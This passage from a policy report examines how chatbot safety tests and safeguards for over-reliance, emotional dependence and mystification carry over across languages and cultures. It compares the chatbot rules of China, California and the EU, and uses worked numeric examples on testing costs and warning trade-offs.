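When laboratories release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Yong and colleagues examined 24 leading models that had such reports. Twenty of the models were widely multilingual, but only five of the reports described any multilingual safety work.

That 2025 count covers every kind of safety work, so a laboratory could be among the five because it translated some requests for criminal advice, even if it tested emotional reliance only in English. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for tests of emotional reliance and mental health.

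A low failure rate in a system card may be misleading if it isn't broken down by language. If 95% of the test conversations are in English and the model never fails in them, an overall failure rate of 1% would mean that it fails in 20% of the conversations in other languages. Readers need the number of conversations and the failure rate for each language, and they need to know whether fluent speakers wrote and graded the tests. If the tests had human participants, readers also need to know where those participants lived.

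### Tests from outside the laboratories

The Collective Intelligence Project runs Weval, to which anyone can contribute tests. This could help with translation problems, because a nurse in Oaxaca knows how her patients talk about despair and which clinics are open at night. But a contributor can be wrong about what a good reply is, so someone else with local knowledge should check the test. People who are rarely online are unlikely to contribute, so Weval could miss the same groups that online surveys miss.

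The project is also using its Global Dialogues surveys to check "digital twins", models that predict how a particular group of people would respond. Agnew describes this as a way to find which communities such models misrepresent. If the predictions were accurate, laboratories could use them to estimate reactions without recruiting people in every country. However, the surveys include too few rural people, and too few people from some regions, to show whether the predictions are accurate for those groups. Predicting what people say in a survey is also different from predicting whether they will follow bad advice.

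### How much testing is enough

Laboratories have two reasonable arguments for testing less. The first is that safe behavior often transfers between languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found some evidence that safety training in English carries over to other languages, although it concluded that developers still needed to work on those languages directly. The governments' results also suggest that safe behavior transfers. People's reactions may be similar across countries too, since Americans, Britons, Indians and Nigerians did not differ significantly in how they reacted to companionlike behavior.

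The other argument is cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting whether a new design increases reliance on wrong answers by 0.2 standard deviations, a laboratory needs 392 people for each of two versions, or 784 per country. At $20 an hour, the rate Ibrahim and colleagues paid, half an hour of each person's time would cost $7,840 per country and $392,000 for 50 countries. A large laboratory could afford this occasionally. But separate results for 24 combinations of age, sex and religion in each country would cost $9.4 million in participants' pay alone, and the next model might need the same tests again.

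These arguments support sampling rather than testing only in English. Automated tests are cheap enough to run in every language a product supports, but fluent speakers need to check the prompts and some of the grades. If the grader misjudges about 10% of replies, checking 200 replies would measure its error rate to within about 4 percentage points.

Yong and colleagues argue for reporting the worst-scoring language, because an average can hide it. If a model fails 9% of the time in 29 languages and 40% of the time in one, its average failure rate is 10%. The worst result needs a second test because it may be partly due to chance. If the true failure rate were 10% in all 30 languages and the laboratory ran 200 conversations in each, the model would typically fail about 14% of the time in the worst-scoring language.

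A minimal plan for tests with people could use five countries. Results from the United States could be compared with existing research. In Japan, people report little trust in AI, but bilingual people relied on it heavily in Japanese. India combines high reported trust with many languages, so researchers could compare Hindi and English within one country. Egypt would add Arabic, in which some models agree with opinions more often. In Brazil, researchers could test whether people really do trust a chatbot more when it is more humanlike.

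Participants would have to see both correct and incorrect advice so that the researchers could measure over-reliance and not just trust. With 784 people in each of the five countries, the study would need 3,920 participants, slightly more than the 3,500 in the ten-country research, and their pay would total $39,200. It could detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations within a country and a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations between the effects in two countries. If the design had similar effects in all five, the laboratory would have some reason to rely on automated tests elsewhere. If the effects differed, the laboratory would know where to recruit more people.

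The results of acting on a reply are harder to sample, but some checks take little effort. For example, someone in each country could call the crisis lines the chatbot recommends to find out whether anyone answers at night.

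## Whether safeguards carry over to other languages and populations

Even a warning that affects people in exactly the same way everywhere can help in one country and do harm in another. Suppose a warning leads people to reject an extra share w of a chatbot's answers, right and wrong alike, and to use another source instead. If the chatbot is right with probability a and the other source with probability q, the share of questions they get right changes by

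w × (q − a).

Blanket warnings about chatbots suit people who have good doctors and reliable newspapers. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a warning sends people elsewhere for 20 of every 100 questions. They gain three correct answers per 100 questions if the other source is right 95% of the time, but lose four if it is right 60% of the time. To help people without good alternatives, a safeguard has to make them reject wrong answers more often than right ones, or put them in touch with someone more reliable than the chatbot.

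### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

Reminders that a chatbot is an AI correct the belief that it is human, and repeated reminders may also interrupt a conversation that has become too absorbing. In the first ten-country experiment, most participants found the chatbot humanlike, although Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had told them it was an AI. Because every participant received this notice, the experiment can't show what effect it had, and ratings of humanlikeness might have been higher without it.

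Reminding users that a chatbot is an AI probably does little about over-trust or mystification, because many people who over-trust a chatbot already know it is an AI. People who ask DeepSeek to read their fate chose an AI on purpose. The word "AI" may even increase trust among the Indian internet users who told Kapania and colleagues that AI is reliable.

Telling people how often an AI makes mistakes might work better than telling them only that it is an AI. Researchers could test this by showing people in several countries either "You are talking to an AI" or "This AI gets about one in five questions like yours wrong", then giving them a mix of correct and incorrect advice. If the second notice made people reject more of the incorrect advice in every country, companies could use it everywhere.

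Reminders that depend on the length of a session miss people who use chatbots often but briefly. China's rules on humanlike AI, which City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates into Japanese, require a reminder for every two hours of continuous use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, requires one every three hours, and only for users the company knows are minors. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 90 minutes every night spends more than ten hours a week with it and never reaches either limit. In Kirk and colleagues' British trial, some chatbots strengthened people's belief in AI consciousness over a month, with sessions of only five to ten minutes.

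### Expressions of doubt

Written expressions of doubt in an AI's answers led Americans to reject wrong answers more than right ones, but bilingual people paid less attention to such expressions in Japanese than in English. An instruction such as "Ask a pharmacist before you take this" may lose less of its effect in translation than "probably", because it gives the reader something to do.

In a review for psychiatrists, Monteith (2026) cites evidence that people may trust a chatbot more, and engage with it more, when it discloses its limitations. The extra trust is harmless if people place it only in reliable answers, but this safeguard makes over-trust worse if they start to believe everything the chatbot tells them because it seems honest.

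Some of the farm advice services in Kenya and Bihar work by voice, and a written disclaimer doesn't help someone who only listens. A voice chatbot has to speak its warnings. Listeners also judge certainty from tone and pauses, so a hedge spoken in a brisk, confident voice may sound like a formality. Kim and colleagues' American experiment used written answers, so it doesn't show whether spoken expressions of doubt work, even in English.

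### Less humanlike design

Making chatbots less humanlike is meant to reduce how attached people get to them and how much they expect of them. In the ten-country research, making a chatbot more humanlike did not raise trust on average, so making one less humanlike may not lower it, at least in a short chat about food.

The better argument for a plainer design is that it might help people learn from a chatbot's errors. According to research that Monteith reviews, after a chatbot fails, customers lose less trust in a humanlike one than in a machine-like one and are less likely to switch to a human agent. But this evidence comes from customer service, and the review leaves out cultural differences.

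Many users don't want a plainer chatbot. In the first of the ten-country experiments, 76.2% of participants said they would prefer an AI more humanlike than the one they had just talked to, and this preference was stronger in countries culturally further from the United States. If one company makes its chatbot plainer, some of its users may move to a rival. Suppose the change cuts harm by 20% among those who stay, but a quarter of users leave for a product that is twice as harmful as the original. Total harm is then

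(0.75 × 0.8) + (0.25 × 2) = 1.1

times what it was before. A rule for all companies would avoid this problem, provided that users couldn't easily reach foreign products.

### Limits on claiming feelings or divinity

Instructing a chatbot not to claim feelings gives users one less reason to believe it has them, but doesn't prevent that belief. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' chatbot had such instructions, and most participants still rated it as conscious. The study didn't test a chatbot that did claim feelings, so it can't show how much the instructions helped. In *CompanionSim*, companionlike behavior, which included descriptions of feelings, slightly lowered trust among readers in four countries. Banning claims of feelings might therefore reduce attachment without reducing over-trust.

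Filters that look for English phrases such as "I feel" or "I love you" could miss the ways other languages express closeness. In Korean, for example, a casual sentence ending can suggest that the chatbot is a close friend or relative, even if it never says so.

Claims of divinity are harder to regulate because religions differ on who may speak for a god and how. One believer might object to any chatbot that speaks as God, while another might see an AI Krishna as similar to an actor in a religious play. A ban on divine characters would apply to both cases. A narrower limit would let the character quote and explain scripture, but stop it from telling a user that the god has chosen him or wants him to leave his wife. This limit would also cover a chatbot that never claims to be a god but agrees with a user who believes he is a prophet.

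### Teaching people about AI

Lessons on how chatbots work could show people where these systems fail and make them seem less magical. But the research that links low AI literacy to enthusiasm for AI didn't test any such lessons. Article 7 of China's rules commits the state to promoting AI literacy without specifying what people should learn.

Some evidence from India supports teaching people about the subject of their question instead of about language models. In Bangalore, people who read why antibiotics don't treat colds were more likely to prefer correct medical advice. A short explanation when people are deciding may help more than a general course on language models. However, a chatbot can also give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

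A course that works in the United States may not suit learners elsewhere. Telling people to check other sources only helps if good ones exist in their language. Examples of a model's errors in English won't prepare someone for far more frequent errors in Tamil. Learning that a chatbot predicts words is also unlikely to change the mind of someone who believes in Bazi. A person who thinks God can speak through any event could agree with everything in the course and still believe God is speaking through the chatbot's replies.

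Researchers should judge such courses by whether people reject wrong answers and still accept correct ones, because lower trust alone is not a success. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. After one course, acceptance of wrong answers falls from 60% to 30% and acceptance of correct ones from 85% to 80%. Learners accept 6 fewer wrong answers and reject only 4 more correct ones. After another course, acceptance of both kinds falls by 30 percentage points. Learners again accept 6 fewer wrong answers, but they reject 24 more correct ones. A survey of trust would probably make the second course look better.

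### Referral to doctors, helplines and clergy

Chatbots don't always refer people to someone who can do more for them. Monteith warns that they may delay referring people who are becoming more depressed or suicidal, and that some chatbots lack access to a crisis line. People with a mental illness may not realize that a chatbot can't look after them in an emergency.

California's SB 243 requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must also report the number of referrals each year, but that number won't show whether anyone got help. For example, if a chatbot made 10,000 referrals, 10% of the people called, and 60% of the callers reached someone who spoke their language, only 600 people would have reached someone who did. The law doesn't require companies to report referrals by language, so a failure among Spanish or Vietnamese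 speakers could go unnoticed.

China's rules instead require a company to contact a user's guardian or emergency contact if the user is clearly at risk of suicide or faces a serious financial loss. California has a similar rule for minors. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that SB 1119, a September 2026 law, requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

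Alerting a user's family can save a life, but it can also put the user in danger. A teenager may be in despair because of violence at home, or because her parents would throw her out for leaving their religion. Users in India and China valued chatbots for letting them speak without being judged, so some may stop confiding in one that might call their relatives.

A detector that works less well in some languages can also raise more false alarms in them. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are in danger. A detector that catches 80% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 800 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. If each alarm leads to a call to the person's family, about 93% of the calls will be mistaken. In a language where the detector catches 60% and wrongly flags 2%, it will raise 600 true alarms and 19,980 false ones. Companies should therefore require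 much stronger evidence to call a parent than to show a helpline number, which does little harm to someone who doesn't need it.

"See a doctor" is poor advice for someone who lives a day's journey from one. Explaining which symptoms justify the journey would help more. A human could also check the AI's advice before it reaches the user, as agricultural officers did for farmers in Ghana.

Referral to clergy raises a different problem because it can favor one outcome, as when a chatbot sends a Catholic who is losing her faith to a priest. Some people also turn to chatbots because they distrust religious institutions. The Saudi respondents who wanted a scholar to confirm an AI's rulings, however, would probably welcome a referral. A chatbot can serve both groups by asking whether there is anyone the user would like to talk to, without guessing the user's religion.

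### The laws in China, California and the European Union

Five government agencies issued China's rules, the Interim Measures, on April 10, 2026. They took effect on July 15, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). SB 243 became law in October 2025. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to chatbots since August 2, 2026.

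| | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 243, as passed in 2025 | Article 50 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots | Those that offer ongoing emotional interaction | Companion chatbots | All that interact directly with people |
| Who must get an AI notice | Everyone | Known minors, and everyone if a reasonable person would be misled | Everyone, unless it is obvious |
| Dependence | Ban on inducing it, and reminders for users who show signs of it | Reminders to take a break, for known minors | No provision |
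| Religion | Ban on content that conducts illegal religious activities | No provision | No provision |
| Language of notices | No provision | No provision | No provision |

The exceptions to the notice rules in California and the EU both depend on a hypothetical typical user. In Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, this user is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". An elderly man using a voice chatbot for the first time may be none of these things, yet a company can leave out the notice because most people would realize they were talking to an AI. Under the Act's preamble, companies should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but the preamble does not mention inexperience or language.

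Xin (辛, 2026) argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* that Chinese and American rules on artificial intimacy differ in philosophy. In this account, American lawmakers treat AI as a neutral tool and let users decide how close to get to it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators start from the user's vulnerability and try to protect existing social relationships. Xin worked from a draft of the Chinese rules, but the final text fits the description because it prohibits flattering users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer.

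The contrast has since weakened for minors. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and amends the section of SB 243 that contains the notices, referrals and reminders (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), the law requires companies to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

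China's rules define vulnerability mainly by age, with separate articles for minors and elderly people. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026) criticize relying on a single criterion and propose adding a user's mental condition. A grieving 35-year-old may be at greater risk than a cheerful 70-year-old, although companies would need to learn much more about users' mental states to tell them apart.

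The Chinese provision on religion prohibits content that conducts illegal religious activities, so what it covers depends on which activities the state permits. It is not a safeguard against mystification, because a chatbot could claim divine knowledge without obviously breaking it. The provision could also discourage companies from answering believers' ordinary questions.

When the Chinese rules were still a draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that much would depend on whether they covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. SB 243 has similar exceptions. Neither would therefore cover a question-answering bot that gave a farmer the wrong dose and led him to poison his crop. Article 50 would cover that bot, but would only require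 that he know it is an AI. None of the three requires a warning about how often a chatbot is wrong.

Fines are small for large companies in China, where the maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). But regulators can also shut a service down, and companies must submit a safety assessment before launching one. The assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service, though a company could complete it without testing how the chatbot treats someone who writes in Tibetan or Uyghur. In California, injured people can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

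### The dispute over adapting safeguards to culture

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue for rules that adapt to culture over universal restrictions. They think the risk of humanlike design depends on who uses it and for what. Restricting it everywhere could take away features that many people enjoy safely, while allowing it everywhere could expose unusually susceptible groups. Their contrast between Brazil and Japan is weak evidence for this. The difference between hedges in English and Japanese is stronger evidence.

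One objection to adapting safeguards by country is that it can turn into stereotyping. Suppose 30% of people in one country and 60% in another over-rely on a chatbot, and a company shows strong warnings only in the second. If each country has 1,000 users, 300 people in the first won't see warnings they need, and 400 in the second will see warnings they don't need.

A company also has to know a user's religion or ethnicity before it can adapt safeguards to it. Few users state their religion, so the company would have to infer it from what they confide, such as a question about fasting or a father's funeral rites. If a record of these inferences leaked or a government demanded it, it could endanger converts and members of persecuted minorities. European data protection law treats religious belief and ethnic origin as special categories of data, which companies may process only under narrow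 conditions.

Liking humanlike chatbots is not evidence that people are safe with them. The Brazilians who talked to humanlike chatbots also reported more trust, which is a reason for more testing. Companies might still use cultural difference to justify doing less, because it would be convenient for them to conclude that Brazilians like these chatbots and so need fewer limits on them.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the level of protection stays the same across languages and only the means vary. For example, a regulator could require that no more than 10% of users in any language accept dangerous medical advice. Companies could then word their warnings differently in Japanese and English, but they couldn't excuse a 30% rate in Japanese as a cultural preference. However, measuring the rate in every language would be expensive.

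### Adapting by country, language, choice or behavior

| Adapt by | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Helplines, laws, local services | Treats everyone in a country alike |
| Language | Wording, politeness, expressions of doubt | Countries with different needs share languages |
| User choice | Tone, extra reminders, a trusted contact | People who over-trust may turn protections off |
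| Observed behavior | How strongly and how often to warn | Requires monitoring and can misread customs |

Country and language are the least intrusive signals for adapting safeguards, because a company usually knows roughly where a user is and always knows what language they are writing in. But the company can't infer much from either about how readily a person trusts AI. A Nigerian and an American may both write in English but need different helplines, while a Mexican in Texas may want replies in Spanish and a US helpline number.

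Letting users choose their own safeguards avoids guessing what they need, but it protects people least when they see no need for protection. Someone who thinks a chatbot is infallible won't ask for warnings about its errors, and most participants in the ten-country research wanted a more humanlike chatbot. Companies could let people add protections but keep a minimum that nobody can switch off.

Behavior is the most direct sign of risk. Suppose the company in the two-country example used signs of over-reliance instead of nationality to decide whom to warn, and these signs identified 70% of the people who over-rely and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. It would miss 270 people instead of 300, and warn 110 people unnecessarily instead of 400. China's rules already require a prominent reminder when a user shows signs of dependence.

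However, the company sees only the conversation. A user who accepts every answer without comment may be checking each one with her sister. Signs of trouble can also depend on culture. If a company treats long conversations before dawn as a symptom of insomnia or dependence, it will flag many Muslims during Ramadan, when people get up to eat before the fast begins. To avoid this, the company could check its signs against what people say about themselves in each community where it uses them, or ask a user who seems to be awake too late whether anything is wrong.
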